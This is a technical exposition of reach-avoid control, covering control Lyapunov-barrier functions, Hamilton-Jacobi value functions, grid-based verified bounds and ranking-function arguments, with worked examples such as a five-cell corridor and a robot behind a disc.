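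W can be pictured as the height of a landscape. The goal is the lowest point of a basin, the ground rises without limit far away, and the disc is a hill inside the basin. Somewhere behind the hill, there must be a pass between the hill and the outer slope, or a second hollow. The ground is level there, so ∇W = 0 and no input can make W fall. Moving this flat spot doesn't help, because the fourth condition rules it out at every safe state except the goal.

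An unbounded safe set is also a problem, even when reaching the goal is easy. Suppose an endless straight wall runs along one side of the plane and the goal is on the robot's side. The robot can always move straight to the goal safely. But the first and third conditions force W to be zero along the whole edge of the wall. That edge is unbounded, so it cannot lie within the set of states with W ≤ 0, which must be bounded.

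Later definitions avoid the second problem and make the first easier to state. Quartz and colleagues use a bounded, closed safe set and require W to be zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and equal to 1 exactly on the edge of the safe set. The safe states are those with W(x) ≤ 1, and some input must lower W at every safe state except the goal. Wang and Krstić define W only inside the safe set and let it grow without bound towards the edge, so the safe set may be unbounded. Neither definition allows a hole in the safe set, because W would still have a saddle point where no input can lower it.

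### When a certificate must exist

A failed search for a certificate may mean that the task is impossible, or only that the search was too narrow. Converse theorems address this doubt by proving that a certificate exists when a system stays safe and reaches its goal.

For safety alone, the most common case is a bounded and closed safe set where h has a non-zero gradient along the set's edge. In that case, h itself is a control barrier function for any safe control system. Mestres and Cortés show that this can fail for unbounded safe sets, where one function that describes the set may be a control barrier function and another may not.

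Adding convergence makes the question harder. Meng and colleagues, whose theorems relate stabilisation with safety to reach-avoid-stay, also prove that a single smooth Lyapunov-barrier function exists under suitable assumptions of stability with safety. Mestres and Cortés call a goal safely stabilisable if some controller, whose output changes at most in proportion to small changes in the state, keeps the system in the safe set and brings every run to the goal. For such a goal, they prove that a compatible pair exists if the barrier condition may use a more general expression in place of a(h). An ordinary compatible pair exists under further conditions, for example if the safe controller keeps runs from coming arbitrarily close to the edge of the safe set.

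Mestres and Cortés point out that the function in an earlier converse theorem grows without bound at the edge, so a controller based on it is undefined there. Their own certificates remain finite at the edge.

Even a smooth certificate does not always yield a continuous controller. Mestres and Cortés give an example of a system in the plane whose safe set is a disc and whose input enters nonlinearly. Only inputs around −1 keep the system safe on the left part of the disc's edge, and only inputs around +1 do on the right part. Inputs from either range work on the edge between those parts, but a gap separates the two ranges, so every safe controller has to jump. This happens even though a control barrier function exists and its condition holds strictly on the edge.

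Quartz and colleagues prove that, for a system with a linear input and a bounded, closed safe set around the goal, a strictly compatible pair V and h exists if and only if a single continuously differentiable W exists. They also assume a mild condition near the goal, for example that small inputs are enough to lower V there. A given W yields the pair V = W and h = 1 − W, which is strictly compatible because any input that lowers V also raises h.

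The other direction takes three steps.

1. At each state, pick an input that satisfies the required inequalities. By continuity, the same input also works at nearby states. Blend these local choices smoothly into one controller. The blend remains valid because the inequalities are linear in u, so an average of valid inputs is valid.
2. Under this controller, the system has an ordinary smooth Lyapunov function, by a classical converse theorem. This function may take different values at different points of the edge of the safe set.
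3. Each run crosses the edge exactly once, if one follows it backwards in time as well as forwards, because the controller pushes strictly inwards there. Divide the Lyapunov function at each state by its value at that crossing. The result is 1 all along the edge and still falls along every run.

Searching for a single function W is therefore no more restrictive than searching for a strictly compatible pair V and h. If no such W exists, every pair has some state where the two requirements cannot both be met with a margin.

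This W is also a reach-avoid certificate for a target that surrounds the goal. Under a continuous controller that lowers W, compactness again implies that W falls at a rate of at least some ε > 0 outside the target. So for any β < 1, every trajectory that starts where W(x) ≤ β reaches the target safely by time β/ε.

### Patching two functions together

The converse proof is hard to use in practice because it requires following every run to the edge. Liu and Fitzsimmons replace it with an explicit formula. They use the opposite sign for safety, so their barrier function B satisfies B(x) ≤ 1 at the safe states and B(x) > 1 elsewhere. They assume that the safe set is closed and bounded, that at every safe state other than the goal some input lowers V, and that at every state on the edge some input lowers both V and B.

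1. Find a width η between 0 and 1 such that some input lowers V and B together throughout the band 1 − η ≤ B(x) ≤ 1. The band must not contain the goal. Such a width exists because the inequalities are strict on the edge and therefore still hold a little way inside.
2. Multiply V by s = (1 − η)/V_max, where V_max is the largest value of V on the safe set. Now sV is at most 1 − η, so it is never above B in the band.
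3. Choose a smooth weight b(x) that depends only on B(x) and rises from 0 at the inner side of the band to 1 at the edge of the safe set.
4. Set W(x) = (1 − b(x))·sV(x) + b(x)·B(x).

Deeper inside the safe set than the band, W equals sV, and some input lowers it. In the band, W is an average of two numbers that are at most 1. Outside the safe set, W equals B and is greater than 1. The states with W(x) ≤ 1 are therefore exactly the safe states.

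It remains to check that W can fall inside the band. Write b′ for the rate at which the weight rises with B. The gradient is

∇W = (1 − b)·s∇V + (b + (B − sV)b′)·∇B.

Step 2 ensures that B − sV is at least zero, so neither coefficient is negative. At least one is positive, so an input that lowers both V and B also lowers W. Without the scaling in step 2, the second coefficient could become negative, and lowering B might raise W.

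Real safety requirements usually come as several constraints, B₁ ≤ 1 to B_N ≤ 1. Their maximum describes the safe set exactly but has corners. Liu and Fitzsimmons replace it with the smooth function

B(x) = (1/τ) ln(e^(τB₁(x)) + … + e^(τB_N(x))).

This is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most (ln N)/τ. The set where B(x) ≤ 1 is therefore slightly smaller, and all of it is safe. With five constraints and τ = 4.5, the excess is at most 0.36. If the barrier condition fails at some point on the new edge, the method cuts that point off with a plane and tries again, up to a set number of cuts.

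A computer also has to check that at every edge state some input lowers both functions. The solver that Liu and Fitzsimmons use can check a claim about all states, but not a claim that a suitable input exists for each one. Farkas' lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, gives an equivalent condition that doesn't involve the input. No suitable input exists exactly when there are nonnegative weights λ₁ and λ₂, summing to 1, for which the input cancels out of λ₁V̇ + λ₂Ḃ and the remainder is not negative. For the point robot at (3, 0), with B = 1 − h, V̇ = 3u₁ and Ḃ = −2u₁. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 cancel the input and leave zero, so the check correctly fails.

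In one example with two state variables, the dynamics are ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = −sin x₁ − u, and the Lyapunov function is V = x₁² + 2x₂². On a laptop, checking the barrier B took less than 0.01 seconds and checking compatibility took 0.42 seconds. B alone could not serve as the certificate because it is flat at a point near (0.13, 0.94), away from the goal. For a power converter with three state variables, checking compatibility took 0.59 seconds. In these examples, the certified regions were larger than those from an established method that searches for compatible polynomial pairs. This comparison is visual because Liu and Fitzsimmons read the other method's regions off published figures.

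Those inputs could be as large as necessary, but real motors have limited inputs. Liu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, extends the method to limited inputs. The patching formula stays the same, but the inputs that lower V and B must now respect the limits, and the check needs additional weights to represent those limits. The two-variable example still works with the same V and inputs between −1 and 1, and the converter works with both of its inputs between −2 and 2. The compatibility checks took longer, at 166 and 75 seconds, even though they ran on a server. Liu attributes the increase to the additional variables. The examples in both papers have at most three state variables, so scaling to larger systems has not been shown and is left to future work in both papers.

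### A formula that rises to infinity at the edge

Wang and Krstić define W = F(V, h), a function of V and h alone, without a band or a weight that switches on. F increases with V and never increases with h. Ẇ is then a positive multiple of V̇ − κḣ, where κ ≥ 0 measures how strongly W responds to h compared with V. The design problem reduces to choosing κ. All states with the same V and h must share the same κ, so a value that works at some of them may have to be rejected because it fails at others.

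Their simplest formula applies if the following conditions hold:

- h has an upper limit, and the barrier condition uses a(h) = rh for some r > 0,
- V and h are strictly compatible everywhere inside the safe set,
- kV(x) < w(x) for some constant k > 0 at every state inside the safe set except the goal.

The last condition means that V can fall at least in proportion to its own size. The function is

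W(x) = V(x)·(h(goal)/h(x))^(k/r),

which corresponds to κ = kV/(rh). A compatible input satisfies V̇ < −w and ḣ > −rh, and therefore V̇ − κḣ < −w + kV < 0. So W falls. Since W tends to infinity as h approaches zero, a run along which W falls can never reach the edge.

One of their examples becomes, after a change of coordinates, ż = y + u and ẏ = u. The safe set is |z| ≤ 1, with h = 1 − z² and V = (z² + y²)/2. A controller based on V alone, u = −0.3(z + y), brings every run to the goal but ignores the limit on z. From z = 0.776 and y = 1.2 it crosses z = 1. With k = 0.5 and r = 1, the formula gives

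W = (z² + y²)/(2√(1 − z²)).

At the same starting point, W is about 1.62. If W only decreases from there, |z| cannot exceed 0.96. The controller based on W starts with an input of about −1.19, twice as strong as the other controller's −0.59, and the system reaches the goal without leaving the safe set.

Wang and Krstić prove that if a valid κ grows too slowly near the edge, W stays finite there and does not stop a run from crossing. Growth like 1/√h is too slow because its integral down to h = 0 is finite, but growth like 1/h is not ruled out. In a linear example with three state variables, both kinds of κ make W fall, but only the faster-growing one, which leads to W = Ve^V/h, also keeps the system from reaching the edge.

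The formula works for unbounded safe sets, such as the strip |z| ≤ 1, which the patching theorem does not cover. But it requires compatibility throughout the interior of the safe set, while patching requires it only on the boundary. The formula also gives no finite value at starting points on the boundary, which patching allows.

Neither construction works for the point robot behind the disc, because no strictly compatible pair exists for it. But (3, 0) belongs to the reach-avoid set, because the robot can go around the disc on either side. A policy that always sends the robot left from the axis would bring it to any target around the goal. Such a policy is discontinuous on the axis, where a tiny change in position switches the route, and a single smooth W cannot represent that choice.

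## Computing the reach-avoid set with a value function

A value function can prove that the robot behind the disc can reach its goal, even though no control Lyapunov-barrier function can, because a value function does not have to be smooth or decrease at every state. It assigns each state the best outcome that any control can achieve from there, and the sign of this number determines whether the state belongs to the reach-avoid set. The drawback is having to compute the function over the whole state space.

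### The payoff and its recursion

Two functions describe the task. The target margin l(x) is zero or less inside the target and positive outside it. The safety margin g(x) is positive at unsafe states and zero or less at all others. Both are often signed distances, where l is the distance to the target's boundary, counted as negative inside the target, and g is the distance to the boundary of the unsafe set, counted as negative at safe states.

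Hsu and colleagues give each run x₀, x₁, x₂, … the payoff

J = minₙ max{ l(xₙ), g(x₀), g(x₁), …, g(xₙ) }

For each possible arrival step n, the maximum is the larger of the target margin at that step and the worst safety margin so far. It is zero or less exactly when xₙ is in the target and no state up to step n is unsafe. J is the smallest of these maxima, so J ≤ 0 means that the run arrives safely at some step. If a run enters an unsafe state before it arrives, every later maximum includes that positive g, so a later visit to the target cannot bring the payoff down to zero.

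The value V(x) is the smallest payoff that any sequence of inputs can achieve from x. The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the reach-avoid set. If the payoff uses signed distances, V(x) = −0.3 means the system can get 0.3 metres inside the target while staying at least 0.3 metres away from everything unsafe.

A value below zero always proves safe arrival, but a value of exactly zero may not. For example, suppose the halving system has the single point 0 as its target and l(x) = |x|. Then V is 0 everywhere, although no run from a nonzero state ever reaches the target. This cannot happen when there are finitely many states.

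The recursion for V follows from separating arrival at step 0 from arrival at any later step. Arriving now gives max{l(x₀), g(x₀)}. Arriving later gives the payoff of the rest of the run, or g(x₀) if that is larger. The better of the two is

J(x₀, x₁, …) = max{ g(x₀), min{ l(x₀), J(x₁, x₂, …) } }

and choosing the best inputs on both sides gives

V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), minᵤ V(f(x, u)) } }.

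A computer can start from a guess for V, apply the right-hand side at every state, and repeat until the values stop changing. The recursion can have solutions other than the value function, so a poor guess can lead to the wrong one. The safe guess is max{l, g}, the payoff for arriving immediately.

### A corridor of five cells

A corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is the target and cell 4 is unsafe. The robot can move one cell left, move one cell right or stay. The target margin is −1 in cell 0 and equals the cell number elsewhere. The safety margin is −1 in cells 0 to 3 and 1 in cell 4. The iteration gives these values:

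| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: max{l, g} | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Round 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Round 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Round 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

In round 1, for example, the best next value for cell 2 is 1, from cell 1, so cell 2's new value is max{−1, min{2, 1}} = 1. Round 4 changes nothing. The reach-avoid set consists of cells 0 to 3. Cell 4 keeps the value 1 because a robot that starts there is already unsafe.

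After round k, the table holds the best payoff for arrival within k steps. The value in cell 3 is still positive after round 2 because the robot needs three steps to reach the goal from there.

The final values are correct, but they are not enough to choose the robot's moves. In cell 3, moving left and staying both lead to a cell with value −1. In cells 1 and 2, even moving right does. A policy that picks an input with the lowest next value, and stays when there is a tie, never leaves its starting cell. Its actual payoff from cell 2 is 2, although V is −1 there. The ties arise because the payoff counts only the best arrival, however late, so waiting a step does not worsen the payoff the robot can achieve, as long as it can still arrive afterwards.

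The value function is flat from cell 3 to the target, so it violates the decrease condition and is not a reach-avoid certificate.

### Getting a policy from a flat value

The easiest remedy is to record when each cell's value first becomes zero or less. This is the minimum arrival time, which is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in cells 0 to 3. It can be defined recursively as zero at safe target states, infinity at unsafe states, and one more than the smallest arrival time among the next states everywhere else. A policy that always moves to the state with the smallest arrival time goes left in cells 1 to 3 and cannot stall. If cell 4 gets the value 4 instead of infinity, the arrival time becomes the earlier steps-remaining certificate with N = 3. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) describes earlier work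 by Reissig and Rungger that computes upper bounds on this time. However, the arrival time does not measure how far the system stays from unsafe states. A state from which every fast route passes close to a wall can have the same arrival time as one in the middle of an open hall.

A policy can also use the whole table and a clock. With k steps left, it chooses an input whose next value in row k − 1 is zero or less. Ties between inputs are harmless because the deadline gets closer at every step. A robot in cell 1 with three steps left may move to cell 2, but then only "left" keeps the value negative, so it reaches the goal on the last step. This policy has to store a separate set of values for each step.

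Discounting removes the tie as well, by making a late arrival worth less than an early one.

### Continuous time and disturbances

In continuous time, a differential equation replaces the recursion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) derives it for systems ẋ = f(x, u, d) with control u and disturbance d. The system must arrive by a deadline N, so the value V(x, t) depends on the current time t as well as the state x. The control acts to minimize the payoff, and the disturbance acts to maximize it.

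As long as both sides play optimally and neither margin determines the outcome, the value stays constant along the run. Its rate of change is ∂V/∂t plus the Hamiltonian

H(x, ∇V) = max_d minᵤ ∇V·f(x, u, d),

which is how fast V changes because of the motion. If the system had to be in the target exactly at time N, the equation would be

max{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) } = 0,

with V(x, N) = max{l(x), g(x)}. The first term keeps V at or above the safety margin. Wherever V is strictly above it, the second term has to be zero.

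To allow arrival at any time up to N, Margellos and Lygeros give the controller an imaginary brake, an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the speed of the whole system. A controller that reaches the target early can freeze the system there until N. The best setting of the brake is always fully on or fully off, so H becomes min{0, H}:

max{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇V)} } = 0.

This is called a variational inequality because it combines an equation with inequalities. The states with V(x, t) ≤ 0 are those from which the controller can reach the goal safely by time N, whatever the disturbance does.

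For example, a robot on a line moves with ẋ = u + d, where u is between −1 and 1 and d is between −0.4 and 0.4. The target is x ≤ 0, with l(x) = x, and nothing is unsafe, so g can be −1 everywhere. The solution is

V(x, t) = max{ −1, x − 0.6(N − t) }.

Where the second term is larger, ∂V/∂t is 0.6 and ∇V is 1. The best control is −1 and the worst disturbance is 0.4, so H = −0.6 and ∂V/∂t + H = 0. The robot can guarantee arrival from any x up to 0.6(N − t), since its net speed towards the target is at least 0.6.

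This V has no gradient at the kink where its two terms are equal. Margellos and Lygeros therefore use viscosity solutions, a standard notion of solution that replaces V at a kink with smooth functions touching it from above or below. They prove that the value function is continuous and is the only viscosity solution. Some earlier formulations had discontinuous Hamiltonians, which caused numerical difficulties.

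This value function also has a flat region, where V = −1 and the gradient is zero, so all inputs look equally good. A robot that idles there can still reach the goal in time because V depends on the time remaining. When little time is left, the second term determines V, and the best input is to move left at full speed.

The reach-avoid set can depend on whether the controller reacts to the disturbance or the disturbance reacts to the controller. Margellos and Lygeros let the controller react to the current disturbance but not to its future. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) treats both this case and the reverse, in which the disturbance reacts to the current control. The reverse case gives a set that is the same or smaller, so it is the cautious choice. For the robot on the line, both cases give the same set because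 u and d enter the dynamics as separate terms.

### Moving targets and obstacles

The brake only works if the target stands still. A frozen robot cannot remain inside a target that moves away. One solution, which Fisac and colleagues attribute to Bokanowski and Zidani, treats time as another state variable, but this adds a dimension to the computation. Fisac and colleagues instead let the margins l(x, t) and g(x, t) and the dynamics change with time, and put the target margin directly into the equation:

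max{ min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V, t), l(x, t) − V }, g(x, t) − V } = 0,

again with V = max{l, g} at time N. It has the same arrangement of maximum and minimum as the discrete recursion. On a grid, the computer works backwards from N in three steps per time step:

1. Use the Hamiltonian to update V from the later time to the earlier one.
2. Replace V by l wherever l is smaller.
3. Replace V by g wherever g is larger.

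In one test, a vehicle with speed 0.5 has to meet a square target that moves down at speed 1.5 and avoid a smaller square that moves down at speed 1. The computed set leaves out a triangle of starting positions directly below the obstacle, from which the vehicle is too slow to get out of the way. Fisac and colleagues compared the edge of the set with an exact solution on grids of 51 to 301 points per dimension. The average error was about a tenth of the grid spacing, and the largest was about half the spacing.

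Their second test is a pursuit game with a moving target and a growing obstacle. An attacker moves in the plane and a defender moves along a line, so the state has three variables. Their method took about 3 minutes on a grid of 51³ points. The earlier method, which adds time as a fourth state variable, took about 1 hour and 50 minutes on a grid of 45⁴ points. The edges of the two computed sets agreed to within a grid cell. Fisac and colleagues call this a gain of two orders of magnitude, though their reported times differ by a factor of about 37. Most of that difference comes from the coarser four-dimensional grid having about 31 times as many points.

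### The cost of a grid

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, three variables need a million points and six need 10¹². At eight bytes per value, the table takes up 8 megabytes for three variables and 8 terabytes for six, and every time step updates the whole table. A common drone model has twelve variables, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate, and would need 10²⁴ points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five continuous state variables.

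Engineers often simplify the model to stay below this limit. In Margellos and Lygeros's air-traffic example, two aircraft on crossing routes must each pass through a window in space and time, despite wind of up to 12 metres per second. Neither may enter a protected cylinder around the other, 5 nautical miles in radius and 2,000 feet high. A full model has five or six state variables per aircraft. Margellos and Lygeros assume that each aircraft keeps exactly to its route on the map, which leaves only the distance flown and the altitude. They also run a separate two-dimensional computation for each aircraft instead of one four-dimensional computation for both, and compare the results at each time step to find possible conflicts. The computed sets exclude the conflict zone and the states from which an aircraft would end up in it. However, the result holds only for the simplified model, because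 a real aircraft can drift off its route.

### Verified bounds on a grid

A grid also introduces errors. The usual solvers become exact only as the spacing shrinks to zero. At any particular spacing, the computed set may include states from which safe arrival is impossible, so it does not prove anything by itself. Tabbara and colleagues avoid this for discrete-time systems by computing an upper and a lower bound on V for whole cells. With the signs used here, their method works as follows:

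1. For every cell, take l and g at the centre and add and subtract the most that they can change within the cell.
2. For every cell and every input, simulate one step from the centre. Enlarge the result to a box that contains the next state from every point of the cell.
3. Run the recursion twice. The upper bound uses the worst margins in each cell and the worst cell that the box touches, and the lower bound uses the best of both.
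4. Split the undecided cells in half along their longest side and repeat, down to a chosen minimum size.

Every state in the cell belongs to the reach-avoid set if the upper bound is below zero, and none does if the lower bound is zero or more, since Tabbara and colleagues count a value of exactly zero as failure. The lower bound is valid only if the computation considers all inputs, because a sample could miss one that works. With continuous inputs, the boxes can be enlarged to cover the inputs between the samples. Under discounting, the upper bound only falls from round to round and the lower bound only rises, so the computation can stop early and still return valid bounds.

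Discounting also gives a policy that does not stall. The policy chooses the input with the best guaranteed next value, and the upper bound on the value at the starting state limits its arrival time. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the success margin by γ = 0.96 and the best possible margin is 0.5. An upper bound of −0.1 then guarantees arrival within 39 steps, because the discounted margin after 40 steps would be at most 0.5 × 0.96⁴⁰, which is less than 0.1.

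One test system is a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. It has three state variables and three possible inputs. On a grid of 120³ cells, the computation took under 3 seconds on a laptop and proved safe arrival for 983,988 cells. Tabbara and colleagues simulated a run from one random state in each of these cells, and every run reached the goal safely within its time bound. ROCS 2.0, a tool for synthesising controllers with guarantees, certified a smaller set and took 18 seconds or 1,443 seconds, depending on its resolution. A conventional Hamilton-Jacobi solver took 8,046 seconds and gave no guarantee, but it solved a continuous-time version of the problem.

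The method is still subject to the exponential growth. With refinement, it classified between 88.0% and 97.7% of the state space for systems with two to four variables. On a bicycle model with five variables, it ran out of memory at 18 gigabytes after classifying only 11.5%. The guarantee also covers only the model's time steps. The car travels 0.3 units from one step to the next, so it could clip the edge of an obstacle in between.

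### Several goals

Many tasks have more than one part. For example, a delivery robot may have to visit two wards, or stay safe after it arrives. A value function for the whole task can often be built from simpler ones. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) prove in *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* that two such constructions remain exact when a disturbance works against the controller.

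The first construction is for reaching a target and staying safe until the deadline, including after arrival. It takes two computations:

1. Ignore the target and compute the value V_A for safety alone, which is the lowest worst-case g that the controller can guarantee from now until N.
2. Solve the ordinary reach-avoid problem with max{l, V_A} as the target margin.

A target state now counts only if the system can stay safe after reaching it. On the conveyor belt that ends in a pit, the target square would no longer count if the system would fall into the pit before the deadline.

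Hirsch and colleagues apply this to drug dosing. The total exposure in a patient's blood has to reach a therapeutic level while the concentration in the kidneys stays below a toxic one. An ordinary reach-avoid controller succeeds once the exposure is high enough, even if the drug still in the blood later raises the kidney concentration above the toxic level. The disturbance represents uncertainty about how fast the drug moves into the kidneys and leaves the body.

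The second construction is for reaching two goals in either order. Without a disturbance, the controller can compute the value of each order and choose the better one. With a disturbance, this method can wrongly report failure. In Hirsch and colleagues' counterexample, only the disturbance moves a point, which starts at 0 on a line and has a maximum speed of 1. Between times 1 and 2, goal A is everything below 0.5 and goal B is everything above −0.5. After time 2, the goals swap places. The disturbance can prevent the point from reaching A and then B by pushing it right, or B and then A by pushing it left, so the method reports failure even though the point always reaches both goals.

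The exact method does not fix the order in advance. It first computes the values R_A and R_B for reaching each goal alone, and then solves a single reaching problem with the target margin

min{ max{l_A, R_B}, max{l_B, R_A} }.

This is zero or less where the system is at one goal and can still guarantee the other.

*Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) extends the idea to longer tasks. When goals must be reached in a fixed order, the computation starts with the last goal and works backwards. At each stage, a goal state counts only if the rest of the task is achievable from there. With a disturbance, this method is exact if postponing the rest of the task never makes it easier. Ordered goals meet this condition if the safety rules do not become stricter after a goal is reached.

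If the rules do become stricter, the method can miss states from which the task always succeeds. Hirsch and colleagues construct an example in which the first goal is open during two time windows, and a new obstacle counts only for a system that has already used the first window. If the disturbance pushes one way, only a visit in the first window leads to success, and if it pushes the other way, only a visit in the second does. Every run satisfies the task through one window or the other, but nobody can tell during the first window whether that visit should count, because the disturbance may still change direction. The backward computation requires a guarantee at the moment of the visit, so it excludes the starting state.

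For m goals in a fixed order, the method solves m reach-avoid problems. If any order is allowed, it solves one for every non-empty subset of the goals, or 2ᵐ − 1 in total. Ten goals then need 1,023 computations instead of 10, each over the full state space.

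## Why progress is harder to prove than safety

In the corridor, the value function has the right sign in every cell but does not favor moving over staying still. Proofs based on such functions have a similar weakness. Comparing each state's value with the best next value is enough to prove that a system can stay safe, but the same comparison for reach-avoid does not prove that the system ever reaches its goal.

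For safety alone, the target margin drops out of the recursion. Suppose a function V satisfies

V(x) ≥ max{ g(x), minᵤ V(f(x, u)) }

at every state. Then the system can stay safe for ever from any state with V(x) ≤ 0:

1. If V(x) ≤ 0, then g(x) ≤ 0, so x is not unsafe.
2. Some input leads to a next state with a value of at most V(x), so line 1 applies there too, and at every state after it.

V can be an approximation of the value function, such as a rough guess or the output of a neural network, as long as the inequality holds at every state.

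### Postponing arrival for ever

The corresponding inequality for reach-avoid is

V(x) ≥ max{ g(x), min{ l(x), minᵤ V(f(x, u)) } }.

If V(x) ≤ 0, then x is again outside the unsafe set, and either x is in the target or some next state also has a value of zero or less. The same two conditions apply at that next state, and the second could hold at every step of the run. The inequality therefore proves only that the system can either reach the target safely or stay safe forever without reaching it. Logicians call this weaker requirement "weak until".

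The exact recursion has the same gap. Suppose somebody builds a wall between cell 0 and cell 1 of the corridor. The robot can still move among cells 1 to 4, and the margins stay the same, but it can no longer reach the target from any of those cells.

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False solution | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

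Both rows satisfy the recursion. In the second row, the best next value for cell 2 is −0.5, so the recursion gives max{−1, min{2, −0.5}} = −0.5, and the same happens in cells 1 and 3. The second row would mean that the robot can reach the target from all three cells, but the wall makes that impossible. Each cell's −0.5 comes only from the −0.5 in that cell or a neighboring one, not from the target.

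Any number from −1 to 1 would work in place of −0.5. An iteration that starts from the false solution stays there, and a training procedure that measures only how well V satisfies the recursion would compute zero error for it.

False solutions do not require a wall. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, give an example on a line, with the dynamics

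xₜ₊₁ = 1.01xₜ + 0.01(uₜ + dₜ).

The control u is between −1 and 1, and the disturbance d is between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is x < −1, and states with x ≤ −2 are unsafe. When x ≥ 0.5, the system's drift and the worst disturbance together are at least as strong as the control, so the system never reaches the target. But if l and g measure the distances to −1 and −2, the recursion still holds when every state with x ≥ 0.5 has the value −0.1, which would make all of those states appear to be winning.

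Discounting removes the false solutions. Li and colleagues prove that their discounted recursion has only one solution, and *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves the same result in continuous time.

### Largest and smallest solutions

False solutions of the safety recursion do less harm than those of the reach-avoid recursion. Every solution of the safety recursion is at least as high as the true value function, so an error can only leave out safe states. For example, a constant V above every value of g is a solution, but if any state is unsafe, this V is positive everywhere and proves no state safe. Solutions of the reach-avoid recursion are never higher than its true value function, at least when there are finitely many states, so an error can only add states from which the system never reaches the goal.

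The same difference appears when the recursions describe sets. The safe set K and the reach-avoid set R satisfy

- K = { x ∉ U : some input leads from x into K },
- R = { x ∉ U : x ∈ T, or some input leads from x into R }.

Both equations can have several solutions. The safe set is the largest solution of its equation, while the reach-avoid set is the smallest solution of its equation. In the walled corridor, {0} and {0, 1, 2, 3} both satisfy the equation for R, but only {0} is the reach-avoid set.

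Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use a classical theorem by Knaster and Tarski to turn this into proof rules. Let F be the operation on the right-hand side of such an equation, and suppose that enlarging its input never shrinks its output. The equation then has a smallest and a largest solution, and for any set A,

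- if A ⊆ F(A), then A lies inside the largest solution,
- if F(A) ⊆ A, then the smallest solution lies inside A.

The first rule proves that states belong to the safe set, and the second proves that states lie outside the reach-avoid set. For example, with A = {0}, the second rule shows that the robot cannot reach the goal from cells 1 to 3 of the walled corridor. Proving progress requires showing that a state belongs to the reach-avoid set, and neither rule does this.

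Chatterjee and colleagues encounter the same obstacle in Markov decision processes, where each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. The probability of reaching a set of states is again a smallest solution. Proving an upper bound on it, such as the risk of entering an unsafe state, requires one inequality per state. Proving a lower bound, such as the chance of reaching a goal, also requires evidence that the goal is reachable. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (2019) describes this difference for programs that make random choices, where a simple rule from 1969 proves upper bounds but lower bounds take more work.

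### Invariants and ranking functions

The missing evidence is a count of steps, like the minimum arrival time, though it does not have to be exact. Let r(x) be a whole number or infinity, and suppose that

r(x) ≥ 1 + minᵤ r(f(x, u))

at every state outside the target, with r infinite at unsafe states. Wherever r(x) is finite, some input reduces it by at least one. A whole number that is never negative cannot fall for ever, so the system must arrive. Computer scientists call r a ranking function and have long used such functions to prove that program loops end.

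The added 1 also rules out false solutions. Suppose some of cells 1 to 3 in the walled corridor had finite ranks, and take the cell with the smallest one. Its rank would have to be at least one more than the rank of a cell reachable from it in one move, but every such cell has a rank at least as large as its own. All three ranks must therefore be infinite. Chatterjee and colleagues prove in general that the recursion for the exact count has only one solution.

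A safety proof uses an invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step leaves. It doesn't need to bound the number of steps. A reach-avoid certificate proves both safety and progress. No run leaves the states where V(x) ≤ β before it reaches the target, so these states act as the invariant. If m is a lower bound for V on the states in this set that are outside the target, then (V(x) − m)/ε, rounded down, is a ranking function on those states. It decreases by at least 1 at each step before arrival because V decreases by at least ε.

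### What a strict decrease demands

A proof of progress has to cover every state a run might visit before it reaches the goal. In Edwards and colleagues' continuous-time conditions, a barrier function needs to decrease only where it is zero, but a reach-avoid certificate V must decrease everywhere that V(x) ≤ 0, except in the target. For comparison, a cubic grid with 100 points per side has a million points, but only about 59,000 of them are on its surface. The difference shrinks with more state variables because a larger share of the grid lies on its surface, about 11% with six variables.

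In discrete time, a barrier function must satisfy its condition everywhere in the sublevel set, but the condition is usually easy to satisfy deep inside the set. A robot in the middle of a hall can step in any direction without leaving the hall, but to make progress toward its goal, it has to step in the right direction even there.

This makes proofs of progress sensitive to small errors. If a neural network approximates a valid certificate V with an error of at most η at each state, its value can be η too low at one state and η too high at the next. The decrease between them then appears 2η smaller than it is, so a true decrease of less than 2η can look like an increase. For a robot that moves one centimetre per step, with V measuring the remaining distance, the error has to stay below half a centimetre, which is 0.005% of V's largest value on a 100-metre route. Errors that change slowly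 from state to state matter less because they mostly cancel out in the difference.

The same error matters for a barrier function only near the edge of its sublevel set. If the true B is at most β − η at the next state, an error of up to η there still leaves the approximate value at most β, however wrong the approximation is elsewhere. A designer can also make the policy steer the system firmly back into the set near the edge, which allows for larger errors.

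A single state where the system stalls is enough to rule out a proof of progress, because no function can keep decreasing while the system rests at a point or goes around a loop. A certificate can exempt such states only if no run from the starting set visits them. Thousands of successful test runs may miss a stalling point like (3, 0) behind the disc, where the robot is safe but makes no progress.

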